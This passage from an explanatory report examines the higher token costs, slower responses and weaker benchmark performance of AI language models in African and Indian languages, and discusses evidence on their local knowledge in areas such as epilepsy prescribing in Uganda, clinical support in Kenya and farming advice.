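At the exchange rate of 5 November 2026, about 94.4 rupees to the dollar, the English bot costs 56,640 rupees a month. Marathi multiplies both input and output by 1.8155, raising the monthly bill to $1,089, or 102,829 rupees. The Odia bill would be 283,601 rupees. A single chat costs 0.57 rupees in English, 1.03 in Marathi and 2.84 in Odia. These sums are small for a bank, but they matter to a free service with millions of users, or to a company that earns little more from each user than it spends.

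The example assumes that customers write as formally as the sentences in FLORES-200 and that everything the model reads is in Marathi. Developers often put English instructions before each conversation. If these were 1,000 tokens long, they would add $250 to each bill, and the Marathi bot would cost 1.58 times as much as the English one rather than 1.82 times. Customers may also use English terms. In Roy and colleagues' shortest Bengali items, such as error messages, the average premium was 1.65, but it was 2.11 among those written mostly in Bengali script.

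In Somide's best-known example, which is much larger, an Amharic assistant on GPT-5 costs $1.35 million a year, compared with $183,000 in English. Somide assumes a million queries a month, each with a 1,000-word question and a 1,000-word answer, which is very long for customer service. Somide also assumes that Amharic needs as many words as English. With Churchill and Skiena's premium of 5.91, the Amharic bill would be about $1.08 million.

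Most AI companies charge in dollars, so a fall in the local currency raises the cost in any language. Somide calculates that the same service became 51% more expensive in Nigerian naira between January 2024 and June 2026 as the currency fell.

### Longer waits and less room

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so an answer that needs twice as many tokens takes about twice as long. Neither audit measured response times, so the table estimates them by applying the Indian premiums to an answer that takes 400 tokens in English, assuming a speed of 50 tokens per second.

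| Language | Tokens in the answer | Time to write it | Text that fits in the window, relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 400 | 8 seconds | 100% |
| Marathi | about 730 | 15 seconds | 55% |
| Odia | about 2,000 | 40 seconds | 20% |
| Santali | about 5,500 | 110 seconds | 7% |

The last column concerns the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. GPT-4o's window holds 128,000 tokens, or roughly 105,000 English words. A short chat fits easily in any of these languages, but the limit becomes a problem when a service adds documents to each question, as a farming advice service might with weather reports and crop guides. In Santali, the window would hold the equivalent of fewer than 8,000 English words, so the developer would have to leave material out.

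Training also becomes more expensive. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training. This is probably too high, because it assumes that the computing needed grows with the square of a text's length. Developers usually train on chunks of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens should cost about twice as much.

### Is the premium unfair?

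AI companies can reply that they charge the same price per token in every language, and that a token takes about as much computing in Odia as in English, so a higher bill reflects a higher cost to the company. Somide accepts that no company set out to exclude anyone, but argues that speakers of languages like Odia pay for a choice of token vocabulary that they had no part in and cannot change.

The choice of model often affects the cost more than the language premium does. In English, the imaginary bot costs 16 times as much to run on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B. Running it in Odia on Sarvam 105B would cost about 5,100 rupees a month, less than a tenth of the cost of running it in English on GPT-4o, if Sarvam's paid service uses the same tokenizer as the published model. These comparisons do not account for the quality of the answers, so the cheaper model may not be an adequate substitute.

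The premium can still change which model is cheaper. DeepSeek's budget model costs less than OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in English (6,800 rupees a month against 9,400) but more in Marathi (20,400 against 17,100). A developer who compares only the advertised price per token could therefore choose the more expensive model for Marathi. DeepSeek halves its prices outside peak hours, which would make it cheaper in both languages.

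A flat subscription costs the same whichever language people use, so subscribers do not see the premium on their bill. The company bears the extra computing cost, which gives it another reason to delay adding a language or to set tighter limits on use. Subscribers who use the costlier languages still wait longer for answers and fill the model's context window sooner.

Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, which used to avoid most of the premium. Arimbur and colleagues compared 10,000 Hindi passages from Wikipedia in both scripts. On GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version needed 40% as many tokens as the Hindi script. It needed 8% more on GPT-4o's tokenizer and 23% more on Sarvam's. Switching alphabets saves little on the newer tokenizers, except in a few languages such as Punjabi, where it still saves 30% on GPT-4o. A service that requires Latin letters also excludes people who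 read only their own script.

### How much better design can remove

Sarvam's tokenizer shows that much of the premium is avoidable. None of the 25 Indian combinations exceeds 2.50 on it, and Santali falls from 13.72 to 1.81. Sarvam needs only about 1% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does, so the lower figures do not come from splitting English badly.

Somide found that Google's Gemma 4 needs about three tokens per Amharic word, compared with nine for GPT-5. Gemma 4's vocabulary is about 30% larger than GPT-4o's, which helps, but the vocabulary's contents also matter. Gemma 4's tokenizer is no better than the others at N'Ko. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a much smaller vocabulary but needs about 30% fewer tokens than Gemma 4 for N'Ko.

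When a tokenizer's size is fixed, reducing the tokens needed for one language usually increases the tokens needed for another. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, built a tokenizer the same size as GPT-4o's. It needs 6% fewer tokens for English, partly because it can store common phrases such as "of the" as one token, and about a quarter fewer for the median Indian language, but 21% more for German and 15% more for Russian. They then tripled the training text for 44 languages that still needed more tokens than with GPT-4o's tokenizer. Afterwards, 33 of the 44 needed fewer, but eight other languages, including Greek, Korean and Polish, went from needing fewer to needing more, and the Indian languages lost part of their gains.

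With the vocabulary more than doubled, to 524,288 tokens, the new tokenizer beat GPT-4o's in 203 of the 204 languages. A larger vocabulary also has drawbacks, because a model must store and learn a set of numbers for every token. Arimbur and colleagues have not tested a model that uses the new tokenizer, so its effect on the quality of answers is unknown.

Existing models are harder to fix, because all their training used their original vocabulary. Churchill and Skiena added tokens for whole characters to a small Llama model from Meta, without retraining it, in 12 low-resource languages. The model's internal representation of a sentence often stayed similar after the change. This is encouraging, but they did not show that the altered model answers questions as well as the original.

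### Do more tokens mean worse answers?

Lundin and colleagues tested whether languages that need more tokens per word also get less accurate answers. They gave 11 models multiple-choice questions on five subjects in 16 African languages. For the ten models whose tokens per word they could calculate, they fitted a straight line relating accuracy to tokens per word in each subject. All 50 lines sloped downwards. The slope was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for the chance results expected from so many tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop of 8 to 18.5 percentage points in accuracy.

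The 50 results are less independent than they look, because they all rely on the same few languages. A shortage of text could also produce the pattern by itself. A language with little text online gets few pieces in the vocabulary, which raises its token count. It also gives the model few examples to learn from, which lowers accuracy. Lundin and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects with their data.

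Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the number of tokens a language needs per word and GPT-4o's test scores in it. GPT-4o averaged 37% on three tests in Wolof, which needs 1.52 times as many tokens per word as English, and 59% in Amharic, which needs 7.36 times as many. Somide concludes that developers can switch to a model with a cheaper tokenizer without expecting worse answers. This does not follow, because comparing languages on a single model doesn't show how well another model would do.

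Regmi and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the tokenizer. They trained small models on Nepali and English using either the old word-splitting rule or the corrected one. With the same amount of computing, the model with the corrected rule was 4.4% better at predicting Nepali text outside its training data. Its tokens were longer, so it had trained on 59% more text. When they gave the model with the old rule enough extra computing to train on the same amount of text, the gap shrank to 0.65%, which could be chance, since they trained each model only once. Most of the old rule's harm in this experiment therefore came from training on less text with the same amount of computing.

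## How well language models work in African and Indian languages

A person who uses a chatbot in Hausa or Odia usually cannot tell whether its answers are as good as those it gives in English. Researchers check this by giving models the same tasks in many languages and comparing the scores. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) is one of the widest comparisons, covering 64 African languages, 15 kinds of task and 22 data sets.

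### What AfroBench tests

Ojo and colleagues gathered 21 data sets that other researchers had published and added one of their own. For the new one, they removed the accents and tone marks from sentences in five languages and had models put them back. Other tasks include sorting news stories by topic, recognising that a bank customer wants to freeze an account, solving school maths problems, translating and summarising. Hausa and Igbo appear in 19 of the data sets, but 60% of the languages appear in fewer than five.

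In one maths problem, translated from English into Yoruba, a boy called Ryan plants two flowers a day. The task is to work out how many he has after 15 days if five did not grow. GPT-4o answered 30, in Yoruba. When the researchers put eight worked examples in Yoruba before the question, it multiplied 2 by 15, subtracted 5 and correctly answered 25. The scoring program checks only the final number.

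Multiple-choice questions are scored by the percentage of correct answers, and translations by how closely their letters and words match a human translation. The researchers tried three to five wordings of the instructions for each task and published the best result, which slightly overstates how well the models perform. On general knowledge, GPT-4o scored 60% with the best wording and 55% on average across all five.

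Running every test on GPT-4o cost about $2,500, so the team also made AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version with seven tasks in English and 14 African languages.

### English beside 14 African languages

*AfroBench* gives these AfroBench-Lite scores, out of 100, for OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version).

| Task | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African average | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African average |
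|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a request | 86.2 | 78.4 | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Sorting text by topic | 89.2 | 83.0 | 89.7 | 84.8 |
| Logical inference | 89.2 | 66.3 | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 84.3 | 70.3 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| General knowledge | 88.0 | 63.1 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| School maths | 88.8 | 57.3 | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| Translation | 70.2 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 47.3 |
| **Average** | **85.1** | **66.0** | **81.0** | **67.0** |

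The models came close to their English scores when they only had to get the gist of a sentence. They fell much further behind when they had to reason, recall facts or write in the language. (The paper's introduction puts GPT-4o's gap at more than 25 points, but its own table gives 19.)

GPT-4.1 has a smaller gap than GPT-4o, 14 points rather than 19, but about four of those five points come from lower scores in English. The scoring program probably failed to recognise some of GPT-4.1's answers, since the newer model is unlikely to have lost nearly a fifth of its general knowledge. Meta's Llama 4 scored 11% on the same general-knowledge exam in English, well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among the four options. The scores in African languages are therefore a better guide to progress than the gap, and they rose by only one point from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

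Among the 14 African languages, Swahili had the highest scores and Wolof the lowest. The web collection that the researchers used for comparison contained about 2.4 gigabytes of text in Swahili and five megabytes in Wolof.

English scores are a poor guide to choosing a model for African languages. Google's Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model (one that anyone may download and adapt), scored 81 in English, not far below GPT-4o, but only 44 in the African languages.

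For some jobs, a small specialised model works better than a chatbot. AfroXLMR, a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 85 at finding the names of people and places in African news, compared with 41 for GPT-4o. Across all the tasks with enough training examples, specialised models beat the best general one by about 11 points. Adapting a general model to African languages was less reliable. AfroLlama, which Jacaranda Health made from Llama 3, averaged 19 across the full benchmark, while the original averaged 29. The extra training may have made AfroLlama worse at following unfamiliar instructions.

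### Progress since 2024

The most widely quoted figure on African languages is an average gap of about 45% between them and well-resourced languages such as English. The technology site The Decoder reported it from an older benchmark, *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024). People translated the benchmark's tests of inference, maths and general knowledge into 16 African languages, later 17. The average includes many small open-weight models. The best open-weight model reached only 63% of GPT-4o's score, according to the published version. AfroBench reuses all three tests, so its results are not fully independent of *IrokoBench*'s.

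Scores for newer models come from the Sahara benchmark, which Adebara, Toyin and colleagues assembled from 30 existing data sets for *Where Are We?* (2025). The same group runs the UBC NLP leaderboard, which gives each model one overall score.

| Model | Sahara score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.8 |
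| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.1 |

GPT-5 came out four months after GPT-4.1 and scored 14 points higher. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored slightly lower than the models they replaced, so an upgrade can make a product worse in African languages. The leaderboard has no English scores for comparison. Its scores also differ from those in the original paper (Llama 3.1 70B scored 27 on the leaderboard and 34 in the paper), so only comparisons within the leaderboard are reliable.

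The newest models on this leaderboard date from November 2025. AfroBench's published results are older. In October 2025, its project page, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still listed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the leading models.

### An Indian university exam

Most tests of Indian languages cover the same 11, which account for more than 93% of speakers. *INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) looks mainly at others. It uses 13,207 multiple-choice questions from a national exam that Indians sit to qualify for university teaching or doctoral study. The questions date from 2012 to 2018 and cover 11 languages, with a further set that mixes Sanskrit and English. Examiners wrote them for Indian candidates, which avoids errors from translating English questions.

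Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the 20 models tested, with 58%. GPT-5 scored 45%, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 43%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same as DeepSeek. Flash and Haiku are the cheaper, smaller models in their families, so Google's and Anthropic's best models might have done better.

Maheshwari and colleagues class seven of the languages as extremely low-resource. Gemini averaged 59% on these and the mixed set, but its scores varied widely. It scored 72% in Sanskrit and 80% on the mixed set, while no model scored more than 53% in Bodo or Santali, and most scored below 36%. Santali has 7.7 million speakers and Bodo 1.5 million, but FineWeb2, the open collection of web text, has only about 800,000 words of each.

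The results don't clearly show that a shortage of text explains the low scores. The published averages imply that Gemini scored about 55% in the four better-resourced languages (Nepali, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia) and about 53% in the six extremely low-resource ones other than Sanskrit. A larger difference would be expected, since Marathi has nearly 2,000 times as much text in FineWeb2 as Bodo. However, each language has its own exam papers, and some may be harder than others. The papers also have no English version, so nobody knows how much of the shortfall is due to language rather than the difficulty of the exam.

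### Translating there and back

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses a test in which a model translates an English passage through four languages in turn and back into English. The test doesn't require separate exam questions in each language. A second model compares the result with the original and deducts 1 point for a slight awkwardness, 5 for a change of meaning and 25 for a complete loss of meaning. A passage passes if it scores at least 80 out of 100.

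The test ran 200 passages through each of eight chains of languages. The table gives the percentage that passed in seven of those chains. Gemini 3 Flash had the best results overall. The two Gemma models are open-weight, similar in size and from successive generations.

| Chain | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0 | 90.5 | 79.5 |
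| Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | 95.0 | 90.5 | 70.0 |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5 | 90.0 | 50.0 |
| Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | 93.0 | 92.5 | 60.5 |
| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | 95.5 | 61.5 | 46.5 |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5 | 60.0 | 2.0 |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini did as well in the four Indian languages as in the East Asian chain. Gemma 4 did much better in them than in the northern European languages, whose speakers are far richer. The African chain was harder for both models, and the chain with Quechua and Guarani, two Indigenous languages of South America, was harder still.

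The study also used a different scoring method, in which the second model gave each passage an overall mark out of 100. Gemini averaged 93 for high-resource languages and 79 for low-resource ones, a smaller gap than the one between its pass rates of 97% and 59%. The low-resource average combines very different marks for the two chains, 86 for the African one and 73 for the South American one.

Errors accumulate along a chain of translations, so these results make each language look worse than it would alone. If the five steps in the African chain were equally reliable, a pass rate of 78.5% would mean that about 95% of passages passed each step. But one language may cause most of the errors, and the test cannot show which.

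Models did worst on informal passages, which contained slang and idioms. The 22 model versions tested passed an average of 31% of these, compared with 62% of the passages that tested basic meaning. This is discouraging for a service whose users write as they speak.

### Which gaps have closed

The best models have nearly closed the gap in translation for Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi. They have also nearly closed it in simple classification tasks for the 14 African languages in AfroBench-Lite, where GPT-4.1 came within five points of its English scores. In maths, inference and translation, GPT-4.1 was still more than 20 points behind. The Indian languages Bodo and Santali were far behind in late 2025, as were the South American languages Quechua and Guarani in April 2026.

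None of these tests includes a model released after April 2026. Gemma's pass rate on the African chain rose from 2% to 60% in one generation, so the 45% gap from 2024 is therefore out of date, and the AfroBench scores probably understate what current models can do. Gemma's progress also matters to small organisations because it is an open-weight model, which they can run and adapt themselves.

AI companies' own multilingual scores are of limited help here. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that developers mostly report results on translated maths contests and general-knowledge exams. Ojo and colleagues report that one standard exam of this kind, published by OpenAI, covers only three African languages. A high average score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well a model works in other African languages.

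### What translated exams measure

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that translated exams measure mathematics and factual knowledge more than language. They ranked six versions of leading open-weight models on a maths contest translated into many languages and found almost the same order as on an English contest (a rank correlation of 0.94). One model's wrong answers in French, Russian and Thai all came from mistakes in reasoning, not from misunderstanding the question. Most models reasoned in English whatever the language of the question.

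This is a good reason not to use such exams to decide which model is best at languages, but they are still useful for comparing one model's performance across languages. GPT-4o solved 89% of school maths problems in English and 57% of the same problems in African languages. The arithmetic is the same in each language, so the gap presumably comes from the language or the translation.

Bad translations can account for some of the gap between scores in English and in other languages. If translators got one problem in 20 so wrong that it no longer had the expected answer, even a perfect model would lose five points in that language and none in English. Translated questions also keep their original setting. A Yoruba problem about Ryan's garden tests whether a model understands Yoruba, but a model could do well on it and know little about Nigeria. Measuring what a model knows about Nigeria requires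 tests of local knowledge.

Multiple-choice questions have the opposite effect, because lucky guesses hide part of the gap. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of answers it knows is

share known = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

where chance is 0.25 for a question with four options. GPT-4o's general-knowledge scores of 88% and 63% become 84% and 51%, so the gap grows from 25 points to 33. A score of 36% in Bodo means the model knew about 15% of the answers. In real use the gap may be wider still, since users want an explanation or a letter rather than a choice among four options.

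Written answers are harder to score. *AfroBench* compares translations with a human version by counting matching letters and words, which penalises a good translation that uses different words. More accurate scoring software exists but does not cover many of the languages. Researchers increasingly use another model to score answers, but a model that is weak in Hausa also scores Hausa poorly. Skorobogat and colleagues avoid this problem because their scoring model reads only English. They also report that their results agree closely with users' ratings of the same models, but those ratings covered Chinese, Japanese, Korean and four European languages, and nobody has shown that the agreement holds for Amharic.

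Models may also have been trained on public test questions and their answers. Companies do not publish their training data, and Ojo and colleagues say they cannot tell how much this overlap affected their scores. The English originals of the translated tests have been online longer and have probably entered training data more often, which would exaggerate the gap between English and the other languages. Skorobogat and colleagues wrote or selected new passages to reduce this risk, though these too are now public.

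### Fluent but wrong

How well an answer is written is a poor guide to its quality in a language with little data, though people often judge by it. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, covering facts, reasoning, technical terms and local culture. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked each answer for accuracy, fluency and completeness using an answer sheet.

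| Mark (percent of the maximum) | English | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.5 | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| Fluency | 100.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Completeness | 93.6 | 76.1 | 71.8 |
| Total | 90.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

Beibitkhan concludes that models keep writing fluently while making more mistakes. One model, Aya Expanse, distorts the table's averages and makes the evidence for this look weak, with fluency in Kazakh falling by 11 points and accuracy by 13. Its makers trained it for many languages, but it often answered in Kyrgyz when asked for Kazakh and wrote garbled Mongolian. It scored 16% overall in Kazakh and 5% in Mongolian.

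The pattern is much clearer without Aya Expanse. Because the total is the average of the three marks, the published figures limit what the other seven models could have scored. In Mongolian, their fluency must have averaged at least 98%, while their accuracy was only 70–72%, compared with 75–83% in English. A Mongolian reader would therefore have seen almost perfect prose even when the facts were wrong. Excluding Aya Expanse also narrows the overall gap with English, from 14 points to 6 in Kazakh and from 17 to 8 in Mongolian.

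The likely reason is that the training data contains far more examples of a language's grammar than of any particular fact. Every Mongolian sentence in the data is an example of Mongolian grammar, but perhaps only a handful mention the dose of a particular medicine. A model may have learned the dose from English text, but it does not always use what it learned when answering in Mongolian, and a user who reads no English cannot easily check the answer.

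One workaround is to have the model translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This raised the scores of two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, by 2 points in Kazakh and 4 in Mongolian. It slightly lowered the scores of the five models trained mainly on English, perhaps because they already do something similar internally. The study used 50 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. It also has only one author, and the model that graded the answers belongs to the same Claude family as one of the models it graded.

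### Languages without a test

The Sahara benchmark covers 517 African languages, but only one of its 16 tasks, identifying the language of a sentence, includes all of them. No other task covers more than 29. Adebara and colleagues used 600 examples per task, so the identification task had on average little more than one sentence per language. GPT-4o did best of the models tested, naming the right language 21% of the time. The task does not test whether a model can answer a question in those languages.

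The 2025 comparison of 20 models mentioned earlier found only 41 African languages that at least one model supports. At least 23 of the 64 languages in AfroBench therefore have no official support from any of those models, even though they are among the better-studied African languages. Nigeria alone has more than 500 languages. Adebara and colleagues blame government policy for much of the shortage of text, since Nigeria uses English officially and recognises only three of its own languages at regional level. This is plausible, but they do not compare countries before and after a change of policy, so they cannot separate the effect of policy from the effects of speaker numbers or income.

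Round-trip translation could make it easier to extend testing, because it needs only English passages and a judge that reads English. It would still miss some basic failures. A model asked for Kazakh might write Kyrgyz instead, translate it perfectly back into English and pass, so someone who reads Kazakh would have to check the first translation.

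## What models know about local life

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests local knowledge directly, with about 7,500 questions about photographs chosen by people in 12 African countries. Translated exams cannot show whether a model has such knowledge, for example of what people in Ibadan eat for breakfast.

### The same question in two languages

Tonja and colleagues hired native speakers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. All of them were fluent in English and lived in a country where people speak the language they were writing in. They took their own photographs where they could and otherwise used openly licensed ones. The subjects include food, clothes, landmarks, local brands and celebrities. After a trial round of 50 questions, the successful writers produced about 450 more in each language, and another native speaker checked them. The 15 languages include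 Hausa, Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu, but not Swahili. (MBZUAI's *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), an announcement by the university where several of the researchers work, gives 16 languages and 13 countries.)

One question shows a rack of snacks and asks which Ugandan company makes them. The question's writer gives the right answer and three plausible wrong ones, in English and a local language, and reads them aloud.

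If a model picks the right company in English but not in Luganda, it has the fact, so the language is probably the obstacle. If it also fails in English, which it handles well, it either lacks the fact or does not recognise the snacks in the photograph. The design cannot distinguish between these two causes.

### Scores in each condition

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a commercial model from Google, and the other two are small open-weight models. In half the conditions, the model chose among four options, and in the others it wrote its own answer, which another model marked.

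| Question | Language | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3n 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, four options | English | 79 | 55 | 50 |
| Written, four options | African | 76 | 41 | 31 |
| Written, free answer | English | 38 | 24 | 15 |
| Written, free answer | African | 38 | 7 | 3 |
| Spoken, four options | English | 82 | 39 | 52 |
| Spoken, four options | African | 73 | 29 | 30 |
| Spoken, free answer | English | 45 | 21 | 22 |
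| Spoken, free answer | African | 32 or 66 | 5 or 15 | 3 |

The published scores in the last row conflict. Gemini got 66% when the prompt named the country and 32% when it did not, although naming the country changed its average by less than four points in every other condition. One of the two figures is probably wrong. (Qwen's 15% for written free answers in English is the average of its scores for the individual languages, because the paper's own average of about 9% does not match them.)

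On written questions with four options, Gemini missed 21% in English and 2% more in African languages, so its main weakness was the subject matter or the photographs rather than the language. Qwen answered half the questions correctly in English and 31% in African languages, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Tonja and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language is the bigger obstacle. They compared *Afri-MCQA* with translated tests of general knowledge and inference. Models lost more points on the translated tests when tested in an African language instead of English. Qwen lost 38 points on the general-knowledge exam, twice as many as on *Afri-MCQA*. But it had started only 25 points above guessing on *Afri-MCQA*, and on both tests it lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing. Gemini, however, lost a smaller share of its lead on *Afri-MCQA*, perhaps because a photograph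 helps equally in either language.

Gemini's score in English fell by half when the four answer options were removed. Lucky guesses explain only a little of the drop, since correcting for them lowers the multiple-choice score from 79% to about 72%. Recognising a name in a list is also easier than recalling it, and a marker may reject a correct answer that is less specific than the expected one. The free-answer scores are closer to ordinary use.

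*Afri-MCQA* has no matching questions about rich countries. Tonja and colleagues point out that models did better in English on the general-knowledge exam (94% for Gemini) than on the African questions, but the exam has no photographs and covers school subjects. Models might find questions about local life in a rich country, such as Danish snack brands, just as hard.

### Rich and poor places

*MultiGlobeQA* (2026) compares regions by testing how well nine models reason about places around the world. In one version of the test, eight of the nine were more accurate about high-income regions than low-income ones. The gap was largest for Gemini 3 Flash, at 5.8 points, while the ninth model, a Qwen model, did very slightly better on low-income regions. Part of the difference may arise because the reference passages for high-income regions were typically 1.4 times as long. Asking the same questions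 in 17 languages made little difference. For the five models tested in all 17, the best and worst languages were at most 5.7 points apart.

*ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia, found that models of every family and size did worst on Africa and Asia. They did well on South America, so the pattern does not simply follow income. However, 78% of the questions concern North America. This leaves few for the other continents, and a model can score well overall while knowing little about Africa.

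*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models made larger errors when estimating what people think in poorer countries and in those with fewer internet users. Income per head accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error between countries, depending on the model.

*Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes at different incomes. CLIP was less accurate on pictures from poorer homes, where the same kind of object also varied more in appearance. A stove, for example, might be a gas ring, a clay oven or three stones around a fire. CLIP is much older than the models people now use to identify photographs, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. *Afri-MCQA* is more recent, and its writers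 could use Dollar Street pictures, but it does not report scores by household income.

### Prescriptions in Uganda and Kenya

The Center for Global Development argues that AI systems lack information about which medical treatments are available in different communities. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how this gap affects prescriptions for children with epilepsy in Uganda. The researchers gave an open-weight OpenAI model doctors' notes on 699 patients from two referral centres. For each visit, the model suggested three possible prescriptions from ten drugs used at the clinics, and the researchers checked whether any matched what the doctor had prescribed.

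Neurologists who reviewed the model's reasoning found that its errors followed Western prescribing habits. The model had information about the drugs but did not account for how Ugandan doctors choose among them, a choice that depends partly on cost, supply and whether a patient can return for follow-up. The table gives the percentage of matches at first visits where the doctor prescribed a single drug.

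| Method | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Model with basic instructions | 44 | 53 |
| Model with instructions designed by doctors | 78 | 77 |
| Model with lessons from 50 patients | 90 | 87 |
| Simple statistical method (naive Bayes) | 71 | 38 |

The system produced the lessons by comparing its suggestions with the doctor's choice and recording its mistakes. It changed its instructions only when a similar lesson came up in at least two visits. All 50 patients came from the first centre, but the lessons worked almost as well at the second. The statistical method also learned from the first centre's records and beat the unadapted model there, but it did much worse at the second.

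The system was still poor at predicting combinations of drugs, matching only 31% of those prescribed at first visits to the first centre. A match also does not prove the prescription was best. Rajesh and colleagues warn that a model that copies local practice may also copy the effects of drug shortages.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a locally adapted tool on actual patients in Kenya. They randomly divided 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, into two groups. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network. In one group, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked each patient's record as the officer filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Its instructions were designed to keep it in line with Kenyan treatment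 guidelines.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but too small to detect a modest improvement.

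The tool had a clearer effect on the officers' decisions. In 2,000 visits reviewed by Kenyan doctors, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher in the group with the tool. Of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal, the doctors judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

An earlier study at the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. OpenAI staff co-wrote it. The paper also describes how much work it took to adapt the tool. Early versions showed red too often when a patient's history lacked some detail. The requests for detail were reasonable, but recording everything would have changed the clinics' routine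 too much, so Penda relaxed the rule.

Both Kenyan studies compared the adapted tool with no AI. They suggest that an adapted tool can improve decisions, but they do not measure how much of the improvement came from the Kenyan guidelines rather than GPT-4o's general medical knowledge.

### Farming advice and local history

In farming, there is more evidence that AI models give vague advice than that they give advice for the wrong crop or season. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) contrasts a typical answer, "apply fertilizer appropriately", with one a farmer could use: apply 120 kilograms of urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting. But a precise dose meant for a different soil can do more harm than a vague answer. Marshall, Lakhotia and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, warn that advice that is sound in one region can be disastrous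 in another.

Researchers in the United States had a model draw only on material from local advisory services. On 160 questions, it made 10–20% fewer false statements than leading general systems. The result may not carry over to countries where advisory services publish less than they do in the United States. In Ghana, the system described in *Pezego-HITL* (2026) checks each draft answer against a list of registered pesticide ingredients and the crop's stage of growth, then sends it to an agronomist.

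Farmers seem to want local detail. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes early tests of FarmerChat, the nonprofit Digital Green's chatbot, in India and Kenya. Farmers were most engaged when the advice took account of local weather, the crop's growth stage and the supplies they could get. According to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future*, 70% of farmers in a 2025 survey said they had applied its advice within 30 days.

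That figure does not show whether their harvests improved. Better evidence should come from *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, a randomised trial in 600 Kenyan villages that runs until March 2027, according to the AEA RCT Registry. The registry also lists *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, a trial in 317 villages that runs until January 2028.

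Models' accounts of local history can be thin even when they are not wrong. In *African cultures and languages deserve to be digitised*, Chukura (2026) describes asking a paid version of Claude for the history of the Shilluk, Chukura's own people and one of the largest in South Sudan. Claude gave a few short paragraphs of simplified history. It usefully added that much of the early history rests on oral tradition and colonial-era anthropology, both of which have biases. This is one person's test, but a reader who wanted more detail would have had to look elsewhere.

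### Can users or search tools supply the context?

Telling the model where the user is may not be enough to solve this problem. In *Afri-MCQA*, naming the country changed the seven models' average scores on four-option written English questions by less than three points. This is a weak test, because the photograph and the question often reveal the country anyway. In Uganda, instructions designed by doctors raised the match with local prescriptions from 44% to 78% at the first centre, but they contained specialist knowledge, not just the name of the country. A mother asking about a child's fever is unlikely to list the drugs her pharmacy stocks, and may not know that the answer depends on them.

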